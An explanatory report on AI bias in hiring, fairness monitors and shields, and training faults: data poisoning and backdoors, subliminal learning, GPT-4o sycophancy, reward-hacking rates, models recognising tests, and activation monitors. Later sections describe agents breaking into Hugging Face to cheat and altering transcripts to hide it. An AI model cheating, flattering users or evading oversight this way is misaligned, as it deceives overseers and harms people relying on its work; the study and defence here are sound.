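Some recent tests found no clear bias. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap for Black candidates was 0.2 points, which was within the margin of error.

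The models may behave well because they recognise the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them identical applications under different names and asked what the request was for, the models usually identified it as a test of fairness or bias. They rarely did so when the applications also differed in quality, and their rankings of those applications still showed no clear racial bias, which makes recognition a less likely explanation for the result.

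Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models, each on 24,024 pairs of applications. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White candidates by 2.12 points. Every later model showed either no significant gap or a preference for Black candidates of up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender. Bias from training can evidently shrink or change direction from one model to the next, so an employer that updates its model has to test again.

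Roy and colleagues found that Indian surnames associated with protected castes and tribes had no significant overall effect on CV scores. Individual scores still differed sharply. One model gave the same CV 55 points under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy", and other pairs differed in the opposite direction. The researchers picked out these pairs afterwards, so the differences may reflect chance more than caste.

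Differences in method explain part of the disagreement. Karvonen and Marks found gaps when they used long company descriptions, which neither Vohra and Ravikiran nor Gao and colleagues used. A model can also pass a test and still retain the association. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found that race, gender and social class affected open-weight models' internal estimates of a user's expertise, even where the answers showed no gap. Changing those estimates could change the answers. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2026), in *Silenced Biases*, warn that some tests count a refusal to answer as fair behaviour, although the preference may remain in the model.

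The hypothetical assistant's 8-point gap is therefore possible, but it is larger than most of the effects in these paired tests. In many of the tests, the preference was for groups that human recruiters have historically disadvantaged. An employer can't infer the size or direction of its own assistant's bias from published averages.

### Tracing a bias to its training data

Most of these experiments measure behaviour. If changing a name changes the decision, the name had an effect, but the result doesn't show which training text, label or rating caused the model to respond to it. Gao and colleagues suggest that later stages of training reversed the earlier preference for White candidates, but did not test this.

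Comparing a model before and after a stage of training gives better evidence. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared the base versions of ten models, which had been through only the first round of training, with the finished versions. The finished models were 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants. For one family, OLMo, the developer had also published the versions in between, and these pointed to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, as the source of the change. That stage also improved the model's selection by skills and experience more than any other, so a developer couldn't simply leave it out.

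The finished models also agreed with one another more. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. An applicant rejected by one employer's assistant may therefore be rejected by another's, even if the two assistants use models from different companies.

Other work on OLMo suggests that different biases enter at different stages of training. Gadhia (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked versions of the model from successive stages to write about people in various occupations. Each later stage made the model more likely to assume the person was a woman. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, studied harmless preferences, such as always naming the monarch when asked for a random butterfly. Preferences that persisted when the prompt was reworded mostly came from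 the first stage, while later stages added many that depended on the exact wording.

Vo and colleagues also searched the fine-tuning data for the source of 1,590 such preferences, but could trace only a small fraction to a particular example. They could search it only because OLMo's developer publishes the model's training data.

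## Measuring and correcting biased outcomes during use

The employer can find the hiring assistant's gap by counting decisions as they cross the execution boundary. A fairness monitor is a program that estimates the difference between groups from this stream of decisions. A fairness shield also changes some decisions to keep the difference within a set limit. Both work without access to the model or its training data, but they require data on each applicant's group, and someone has to decide what counts as a gap.

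### Three measures

Demographic parity compares the share of each group that the assistant selects. The impact ratio, which Anzenberg and colleagues used, is the lower share divided by the higher one. New York City's mandatory bias audits use a ratio of this kind. Equal opportunity compares selection rates only among applicants who would do the job well.

In the table, n is the number of applicants in a group, s is the number selected, m is the number who were suitable, and k is the number of suitable applicants the assistant selected.

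| Measure | Formula | Data it needs | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | s_A/n_A − s_B/n_B | Group and decision | 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08 |
| Impact ratio | (s_B/n_B) ÷ (s_A/n_A), lower rate on top | Group and decision | 0.22 ÷ 0.30 = 0.73 |
| Equal opportunity gap | k_A/m_A − k_B/m_B | Group, decision and later outcome | Unknown |

The third value is unknown because the example has no data on which applicants would do well. Suppose a skills test later showed that 500 people in each group were suitable, and the assistant had selected 240 of those in group A and 180 of those in group B. The equal opportunity gap would be 48% − 36% = 12 percentage points.

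Real employers seldom have such figures, because they learn how the people they hire perform but not how rejected applicants would have performed. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) assumes for this measure that the truth about each person becomes known after the decision. That assumption fits a skills test that everyone takes, but not most hiring or lending.

The difference and the ratio between two groups' selection rates use the same counts but can give different impressions. Rates of 90% and 82% differ by 8 points, as do rates of 10% and 2%, but the ratio is 0.91 for the first pair and 0.20 for the second.

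### How many applicants it takes

An even-handed assistant will also produce gaps by chance. A standard formula gives the number of applicants per group that an employer needs to detect the 8-point gap reliably:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.22 × 0.78) ÷ 0.08² ≈ 470

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so an assistant with no real gap would cause a false alarm one time in twenty. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. The middle bracket measures how much the two rates vary by chance.

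The hypothetical employer has 1,000 applicants per group, which is more than enough to detect the bias. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 times. A firm with 100 applicants per group would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the same bias.

Smaller gaps take far more data to detect because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Detecting a difference between 30% and 26% takes about 2,000 applicants per group, and a difference between 30% and 28% takes about 8,000. Many of the effects in the language-model hiring experiments were only a few percentage points, so most employers couldn't detect them from their own decisions.

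The formula also assumes that the employer tests only once, after a number of applicants chosen in advance. If the employer repeats the test after every decision and stops at the first significant result, it will eventually find a "gap" even if the assistant treats the groups equally.

### Monitors that update after each decision

The monitors that Henzinger and colleagues designed are built for repeated checking. In the simplest case, the monitor pairs the first decision on a group A applicant with the first on a group B applicant, the second with the second, and so on. A pair scores 1 if the assistant selected only the group A applicant, −1 if it selected only the group B applicant, and 0 if it treated both the same way. After t pairs, the monitor calculates:

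new estimate = ((t − 1) × old estimate + new score) ÷ t

margin of error = √(2 ln(2/δ) ÷ t)

Here δ is the chance of error the employer accepts, say 0.05. If the scores of the first 999 pairs add up to 79, the estimate is 0.079. If the assistant then selects only the group A applicant in the next pair, the total rises to 80 and the estimate to 0.080, with a margin of 8.6 points.

The monitor therefore reports a gap of −0.6 to 16.6 points and can't yet rule out zero, although the ordinary test could. If the estimate stayed at 8 points, ruling out zero would take about 1,150 pairs. The margin is wide because it has to be valid whatever the true selection rates are.

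This margin is "pointwise", meaning it has a 95% chance of being right at any one moment. Over a long enough run, it will almost certainly be wrong at some point. Henzinger and colleagues also give a "uniform" margin, which has a 95% chance of never being wrong. The uniform margin is better for an employer that plans to act on the first alarm, but it is still about 19 points after 1,000 pairs. Ruling out zero with it would take nearly 6,000 pairs.

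Monitoring is much harder when hidden conditions link one decision to the next. Henzinger and colleagues simulated a bank whose monitor received each applicant's group and the decision but not the credit score. The monitor would have needed about a trillion observations to narrow its margin of error to 0.1. After 700 million steps, its estimate had almost settled, but the margin still covered every possible value. The margin was this wide in large part because the method used a very cautious assumption about how long the bank's past could influence new decisions. Computing time was a smaller obstacle, since an update typically took well under a millisecond.

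These monitors also rely on the decision-maker's underlying behaviour staying the same. If the employer switches to a new model in June, the decisions from January to May will obscure a change in the gap, so the monitor should start again.

Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, present a tool that makes monitoring easier to set up. It extends RTLola, a language for writing monitors, so that a rule looks much like its mathematical definition. The employer's 8-point limit would take one line:

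`trigger abs(selected.prob(given: group_a) - selected.prob(given: group_b)) > 0.08`

A longer rule for COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, shrank from 30 lines to 13. FairMon plots the rates as decisions arrive and marks each violation with a red bar. A user can limit a rate to a recent period, or pull it towards an assumed value while there is little data. The plotted rates are the shares observed so far, without the guaranteed margins of Henzinger and colleagues.

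Baumeister and colleagues also ran FairMon on real Google Play Store records for December 2025, taken from an EU database in which large platforms must give reasons for their moderation decisions. Software handled more than 90% of the moderation decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80% but rose to nearly 100% at weekends. An outsider can therefore find a pattern in a company's decisions without access to its systems. This pattern concerns how Google made the decisions and doesn't show that German speakers got worse ones.

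### A shield with an 8-point limit

When a decision would break the 8-point limit, a shield overturns it before it takes effect instead of holding it. Suppose the assistant has selected 30 of 100 applicants from group A and 22 of 100 from group B, so the gap is exactly 8 points. The assistant then proposes rejecting the next applicant, who is from group B. That would lower group B's rate to 22/101, or 21.78%, and widen the gap to 8.22 points. The shield selects the applicant instead, which raises group B's rate to 23/101, or 22.77%, and narrows the gap to 7.23 points.

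The same rule can also work against an applicant. If the next person had been from group A and the assistant had proposed an interview, granting it would have raised the gap to 8.69 points. The shield would instead have rejected that person, leaving a gap of 7.70 points.

*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes a "naive shield" that does nothing until a limit on group rates is at risk and then takes full control. An applicant's result can therefore depend on arriving a minute earlier or later. Like any control based on group rates, the shield should start only after a minimum number of decisions.

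### Planning the corrections

The shields in *Fairness Shields* plan ahead to keep the total penalty for changing recommendations as low as possible. The employer sets a limit on the gap and a number of decisions, T, after which the gap must be within that limit. For each applicant, the shield receives the group, the assistant's recommendation and the penalty for changing it, but not the CV. It also starts with an estimate of how often each combination of group, recommendation and penalty will occur.

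The method for finding the cheapest plan is dynamic programming, which solves the last decision first and works backwards. A final state costs nothing if the gap is within the limit, and has infinite cost if it isn't. For every earlier state, the program calculates:

expected cost = Σ (probability of the next case) × min(cost after keeping the recommendation, cost after changing it + c)

The sum covers every case that could come next, and c is the price of the change.

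For example, a run might have 20 decisions, a 15-point limit on the gap in selection rates, and a penalty of 1 for every change. After 19 decisions, the assistant has selected 4 of 10 applicants from group A and 2 of 9 from group B. If the last applicant is from group B, the shield has to select that person, because the gap would be 10 points after a selection and 20 after a rejection. If the last applicant is from group A, the shield has to reject that person, because the gap would be 14.1 points after a rejection and 23.2 after a selection.

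The assistant normally rejects 78% of group B and selects 30% of group A. If the next case is equally likely to come from either group, the expected cost is 0.5 × 0.78 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.54. The program stores this number and uses it to compare the options at decision 19, then works backward in the same way to the first decision.

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with T, which would make this approach impractical for long runs. But the gap depends on only four counts, so the program can treat all histories with the same counts as one state. For 100 decisions, it computed a demographic parity shield in about a second.

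The resulting shield keeps the gap within the limit at decision T on every run. If the estimates about future applicants are wrong, the shield alters decisions more than necessary, but the limit still holds. The shield does not guarantee that the gap stays within the limit before decision T.

Cano and colleagues tested the shields on simulated sequences of decisions by small classifiers. Without a shield, the demographic parity gap exceeded the limit in 44% of cases and the equal opportunity gap in 65%. With a shield, neither gap exceeded it in any run.

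The shields reduced the classifiers' accuracy, sometimes severely. With a 10-point limit on demographic parity, the average loss ranged from about zero to 8.7%. With the same limit on equal opportunity, it was between 52% and 54% for gender in German Credit, a set of old loan records. Lower accuracy doesn't always mean worse decisions, because the labels treated as correct in such datasets may reflect past discrimination, but any lender would find it hard to accept a loss of more than half.

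Cano Córdoba (2025) points out in *Towards Responsible AI* that a shield can satisfy the limit by accepting every applicant or rejecting every applicant, because the gap is then always zero. The order in which applicants arrive can force a better shield to do the same. Suppose the limit is 8 percentage points over ten decisions and the first nine applicants are all from group A. If the tenth is from group B, that group's acceptance rate will be either 0% or 100%, so the shield can stay within the limit only if it accepted all nine or rejected all nine.

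Meeting the limit in every quarter doesn't ensure meeting it over the year, either. With numbers chosen to fit one of Cano Córdoba's examples:

| Period | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 20 (5%) | 1 of 80 (1.25%) | 3.75 points |
| Second | 79 of 80 (98.75%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 3.75 points |
| Both | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 60 points |

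Here the combined figure is arguably the misleading one, because the two groups had similar chances within each period and most of group B happened to apply when there were few vacancies.

For employers that need to meet the limit at regular intervals, Cano and colleagues also designed shields that compute a new plan for each period from the full history. These shields met the limit in every test run. Another design keeps each group's selection rate within fixed bounds and stops intervening when a period has too few applicants from one group. It met the equal opportunity limit in only 56.4% of runs.

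### Energy shields

An energy shield intervenes at random, with a probability that rises with the gap. *Energy Shields for Fairness* borrows the name from physics, where a ball in a bowl feels a stronger pull the further it is from the bottom. One of the paper's formulas for the probability is:

probability = 1 − exp(−128 × (gap − target)²)

With a target of zero, the probability of a reversal is about 19% at a gap of 4 points, 56% at 8 points and 84% at 12 points. The shield applies this probability only to decisions that would move the gap away from the target. The group B applicant whom the naive shield was certain to select would now have a 56% chance of a reversal.

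The employer sets two acceptable ranges for the gap, a wider one for the short term and a narrower one for the long term. After a starting period, the gap stays within the wider range with high probability, and it eventually settles in the narrower one. The short-term guarantee needs reasonably good estimates of how the assistant treats each group. If the assistant's behaviour keeps changing in unknown ways, no useful shield can guarantee that the gap will settle at a chosen value.

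By the paper's equations, the shield would have to settle at reversing about 7.4% of the decisions that widen the hiring assistant's 8-point gap to eliminate it. About 22 of every 1,000 applicants in group A would lose an interview and about 58 of every 1,000 in group B would gain one, giving both groups a selection rate of 27.8%.

The paper compares energy shields with two of the earlier designs on three standard datasets. The averages below cover 18 combinations of dataset, protected group and training method, with 500 decisions in each:

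| Shield | Final gap | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Energy shield | 2.6 points | 24.7 |
| Same plan reused each period | 3.6 points | 23.5 |
| New plan each period | 7.2 points | 5.9 |

The energy shield achieved the smallest gap, but it also had a stricter goal. All three had to keep the gap within 15 points, and only the energy shield aimed for 7.5. An employer satisfied with 15 points would do better with a new plan each period, which changed about a quarter as many decisions. The energy shield also missed its long-term goal in one German Credit test, where the gap was 9.5 points after 500 decisions.

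### From standard datasets to employers

None of these experiments applied a shield to an organisation's live decisions about people. The shield tests used public datasets about income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending, with simple classifiers instead of language-model agents. A program drew people from each dataset at random, one at a time, and the underlying population never changed. In the Google Play test, FairMon monitored a real company's decisions but did not intervene in them.

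Employers work under different conditions. Many compare a whole batch of applicants before choosing anyone, and most have a fixed number of interviews. If the employer can interview only 520 people, each extra selection from group B takes a place from someone else. The employer's decisions may also influence who applies next, an effect Cano Córdoba leaves out. And if a recruiter makes the final choice, the shield can correct only the assistant's recommendations, so its guarantee no longer covers who gets an interview.

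An employer may not have the group labels that the measurements and corrections rely on, and some applicants will decline to give them. Collecting the labels creates a store of sensitive data, which is why Baumeister and colleagues hope to add formal privacy protections to FairMon. An employer could guess applicants' groups from their names, but wrong guesses would distort both the measurements and the corrections.

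Even with perfect labels, the size of the gap depends on the measure. Suppose 50% of group A and 40% of group B are suitable for a job, and an assistant selects exactly the suitable people. The equal opportunity gap is zero, but the demographic parity gap is 10 points. A shield that limits the demographic parity gap to 8 points would turn away suitable people from group A, select unsuitable ones from group B, or both. Demographic parity makes more sense if the employer has reason to think the groups are equally suitable, or doesn't trust its own test of suitability.

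A gap of zero can also hide differences within the groups. Suppose the assistant selects 40% of men and 20% of women in group A, but 20% of men and 40% of women in group B. If each group has equal numbers of men and women, both have an overall rate of 30%. Yet the rates for men differ by 20 points between the groups, as do the rates for women. The employer could monitor all four subgroups, but each would have fewer applicants. The energy shields handle only two groups so far.

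A shield also has no information about merit beyond the recommendation and the cost of changing it. Cano and colleagues suggest basing that cost on the classifier's confidence, so that the shield changes mainly borderline decisions, but their experiments gave every change the same cost. Confidence is a doubtful guide when the model is biased, because if the assistant is confidently wrong about strong candidates from group B, the shield will be least likely to overturn those rejections.

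The model stays the same. If the employer turns off the shield, the gap returns, and the same bias may affect the assistant's written assessments or any other task the employer gives it.

### The legal objection

A shield decides some cases differently because of the applicant's group, which discrimination law often forbids. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) suggests separate acceptance thresholds for each group as a gentler alternative to reversing decisions. For an American employer, these would be very close to the different cut-offs that the Act bars. A court might not treat an AI's recommendation as a test, but the general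 ban on treating applicants differently by race or sex would still apply.

Good intentions are a weak legal defence. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did much better than Black candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled this illegal because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would itself have broken the law.

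European law gives employers somewhat more leeway. In 1995 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. Two years later it accepted a similar rule that required officials to consider each candidate's circumstances. A shield's preference is automatic, like the Bremen rule's, and the shield can't check whether two candidates are equally qualified.

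Defenders of correction can reply that the assistant has already treated people differently by group. If 80 people in group B lost interviews because of bias, leaving the decisions alone preserves that discrimination. This is a strong reason to act, but it doesn't fully justify a shield, because the shield can't identify those 80 people. It gives interviews to whichever members of group B apply when the gap is too wide, and it may take interviews from people in group A who had earned them.

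The employer can also use the measurement without the automatic correction. When the gap passes the limit, a recruiter could reread the borderline files from both groups, with names removed, and apply the same standard to all of them. This is slower and doesn't guarantee a gap of any particular size, but nobody gets or loses an interview because of a group label.

The employer can also change the procedure for everyone, for example by rewriting the prompt, switching to another model or dropping a requirement that the job doesn't need. Under *Ricci*, employers may consider, before they use a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. After the change, the employer would have to measure the gap again among new applicants. If the gap had fallen from 8 points to 4, confirming that a gap remained would take about 2,000 applicants from each group.

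## Other properties set in training, and who can inspect a model's internals

The hiring assistant makes many decisions, so an employer can measure its gap by counting them by group. Other faults from training don't show up in such a count. A model may react to a phrase that nobody at the company has ever typed, or agree too readily with whoever is using it. In both cases the gate receives ordinary text, and finding the source of the fault takes access that most deployers don't have.

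### Poisoned training data

Poisoning means planting examples in training data so that a model learns something its developer doesn't want. The attacker often wants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Developers collect much of their data from the public web, which outsiders can edit, so an attacker may not need access to the developer's systems.

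Earlier research assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption poisoning them would take far more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The backdoor they used made a model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

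One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest models, they made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A deployer that fine-tunes a model on data from contractors therefore can't count on a large dataset to dilute a few bad examples.

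Suppose someone has poisoned the hiring assistant's model so that it favours any CV containing a certain three-word phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives a trillion possible phrases, and a tester who tried a million a day would need about 2,700 years to get through them. Trying phrases that resemble the trigger wouldn't help much either. In an experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, similar-looking triggers seldom set it off.

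A gate can stop recognisable behaviour, such as gibberish or instructions for making a weapon, even if nobody knows what triggers it. But an interview invitation that an applicant got through a backdoor looks like any other invitation.

The developer can screen its data before training, or continue training on clean data afterwards. Clean training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. They also studied only simple behaviours, so a hidden preference in hiring might take more or fewer than 250 documents.

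### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Developers often train one model on text that another model wrote. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that this can pass on traits the text never mentions, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone. When they later ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes gives answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

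A careful reader of poisoned data might notice the trigger, but the data here contains only numbers, so a filter that searches for unwanted content has nothing to remove. The trait then stays hidden until a request elicits it. If a vendor fine-tuned the hiring assistant on CV summaries from another model, the assistant might pick up that model's preference for certain universities, although the cat experiments are only indirect evidence for this. The employer could find the preference by testing pairs of CVs that differ only in the university, but the test would not show whether the preference came from the other model or from the web.

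Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Another team reported it in a small Gemma model. The 2026 follow-up attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, developers may be able to avoid the effect by fine-tuning another way. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the follow-up concentrated on open-weight models, and outsiders can't easily check the explanation on OpenAI's models.

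The developer is in a better position because it can record which model wrote each batch of training examples, and can ask the student model the same questions before and after fine-tuning to find out what changed.

### A model that agreed too much

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as flattering them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

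OpenAI traced the problem to its training rewards. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People often like to hear that they are right, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree with them. OpenAI believed that the new reward, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

A gate would have trouble catching sycophancy in a single answer, because agreement is correct when the user is right. An employer can test for it by asking the same question with opposite opinions attached. A recruiter could tell the assistant that applicant 5310 seems weak, then say in a new conversation that the applicant seems strong. If the assistant agrees both times, at least one of its assessments isn't based on the file. Sycophancy also makes human approval less useful, since a recruiter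 who leans towards rejection will receive reasons to reject.

OpenAI could repair the fault for all of ChatGPT's users by restoring an earlier version. For the longer term, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised changes to training and to system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. A deployer can rewrite its own prompt, but it can't remove a reward from past training, and it may not notice when the supplier changes the model. Willison (2025) points out that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had already received five major updates. An employer should therefore use a fixed version where the supplier offers one, and repeat its tests before moving to the next.

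### How often models cheat

Training with rewards can also teach a model reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task without doing what the task was meant to require, for example by finding the answer key or altering the grading program. If the score is the reward, training strengthens whatever behavior produced it.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a tracker that compares how often AI agents cheat in the same 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. At the high end, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

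Cheating rates are higher on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11%, and the next best model had 39%. Grok scored 78% and Gemini 75%. A model's rate depends on the test, but Opus 5.5 cheats far less than the Grok and Gemini models in both sets of results.

Gray Swan says that models often learn reward hacking in training, which is probably right, but a cheating rate isn't evidence of it. A model might have a low rate because its developer rewarded honest work from the start, because later training suppressed a cheating habit it had already learned, or because it recognised the scenarios as a test. An employer can use the rates to choose a model without knowing which explanation is correct. The explanation matters more for predicting how the model will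 behave on a different task.

Comparing related models gives better evidence about the cause. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models and found reward hacking rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It also compared R1-Zero with a sibling model, DeepSeek-V3, to examine the effect of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. An outsider could make this comparison because DeepSeek had published both models. Few developers publish versions of a model from both before and after a single stage of training.

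A deployer can reduce cheating without knowing its cause. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes that closed off shortcuts lowered the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% in relative terms, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents still completed as many tasks. Suppose the hiring assistant could mark an application as "reviewed" without opening it. The employer could have the gate refuse that status until the execution path includes reading the file. This wouldn't make the assistant read it carefully, and other shortcuts may remain. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, so a low published rate may not hold for a difficult job.

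### What each level of access can show

An auditor who can only send requests and read the answers has black-box access. All the tests of cheating above can work this way. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and lists several advantages, including that it works on any kind of model and lets the auditor try inputs that haven't yet come up in use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits need more access. The usual next step is white-box access, which lets the auditor examine the model's weights and activations.

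*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also said that black-box results are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice. This is harder to defend now that models often recognise tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often tried to work out what a test was checking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one might expect the opposite from a model that behaves well because someone is watching. Models with better test results still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were more useful for comparing models than for predicting exactly how often a model would behave well.

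An auditor with access to a model's activations can look for things that its answers leave out. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain much of the information in the activation.

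Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognized it was being tested, although its answers didn't mention this. The team checked the finding with other methods. In a separate trial, AI agents had to identify a fault that researchers had deliberately introduced into a model. Agents with the descriptions did better than those without, and could succeed even when they had no access to the faulty model's training data.

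The method can also show that a model has inferred a user's gender or occupation from context. For the hiring assistant, it might reveal that the model had inferred an applicant's gender from a CV without a name, but it wouldn't prove that the inference affected the decision. The training rewards descriptions for being useful in rebuilding, not directly for being true, so an auditor needs to confirm anything important in another way. Changing a decision inside the model, as Karvonen and Marks did with their correction for hiring bias, requires the same access.

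Examining activations still may not reveal which document or reward caused a fault. Finding the cause requires the training data and the developer's records. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements to give four outside organisations some of this access. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms, which cover training data, source code, monitoring systems and checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in training). One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. They will assess, among other things, the claim that training did not give the models an incentive to work covertly against their developer's intentions, which queries to the finished model couldn't settle.

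OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company also plans to bring in outside evaluators, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

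An ordinary employer has none of this access and usually has to rely on documents from the developer. The table shows what each level of access could reveal about the faults above.

| Fault | Queries alone | Weights and activations | Training data and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | The behaviour, if a tester finds the trigger | Possibly signs of a hidden response | The planted documents, if someone recognises them |
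| Trait from another model | The trait, if someone tests for it | Possibly signs of the trait before anyone asks about it | Which model wrote the examples |
| Sycophancy | How often answers follow the user's opinion | Possibly signs that the model had a different answer | Which rewards favoured agreement |
| Cheating | How often it happens in a given test | Activity linked to cheating, even if the text hides it | Which training tasks rewarded it |

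More access doesn't always make a problem easier to detect. A search through billions of training documents could miss 250 poisoned ones, while a filter on the model's answers might catch their effect immediately.

### Monitors that read activations

An activation monitor uses white-box access to a model while it is running. Anthropic's weapons filter already uses one, a linear probe with weights learned from examples. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a signal for cheating that researchers found by taking the difference between average activations on simple artificial pieces of code with and without cheating. Karvonen and Marks found their directions for race and gender in much the same way.

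Suppose a model had only three activations. They average (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) when the model cheats and (0.2, 0.2, 0.1) when it works honestly. Subtracting one from the other gives the direction (0.6, 0, 0.4). While the model works on a new task, the monitor multiplies each activation by the matching number and adds the results. For activations of (0.7, 0.9, 0.4):

score = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58

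The cheating average would score 0.68 and the honest average 0.16. With a threshold halfway between them, at 0.42, the monitor raises an alarm. The second activation is high, but it has no effect on the score because it doesn't differ between cheating and honest work. A real model has thousands of activations at each layer, but the arithmetic is the same.

A direction found this way might reflect an accidental feature of the examples. To check, Goodfire's researchers searched internet text for the passages that produced the strongest signal. One passage described computer makers who design machines to be fast only during speed tests. The probes also detected cheating that monitors of the model's written reasoning had missed, and they worked on tasks unlike those used to build them. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a financial interest in these results.

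The company reports that three open-weight models cheated in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. It counts copying a remembered solution and reasoning about hidden tests as cheating, so its figures aren't comparable with Gray Swan's.

Checking a model's text has become less reliable. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire says some of the models tried to alter their own transcripts to hide what they had done. An employer that kept only those transcripts might have had a false record, whereas an activation monitor doesn't rely on the model's account of its work.

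The organisation that runs the model has access to its activations, so it can add such a monitor and pause the model partway through an answer, before the model has proposed an action. An API customer can't do this. The supplier could send a monitor's score with each answer, but the customer would have to trust the supplier to compute it properly.

An employer that runs an open-weight model can build its own monitor if it has staff with the skills. It would need examples of the behaviour it wants to catch, and would have to retest the monitor whenever it changed the model. Like a text filter, the monitor would also raise false alarms.

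Anthropic already runs production monitors that build on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the company's interpretability team, says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has shifted its main effort from trying to explain completely how models work to research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

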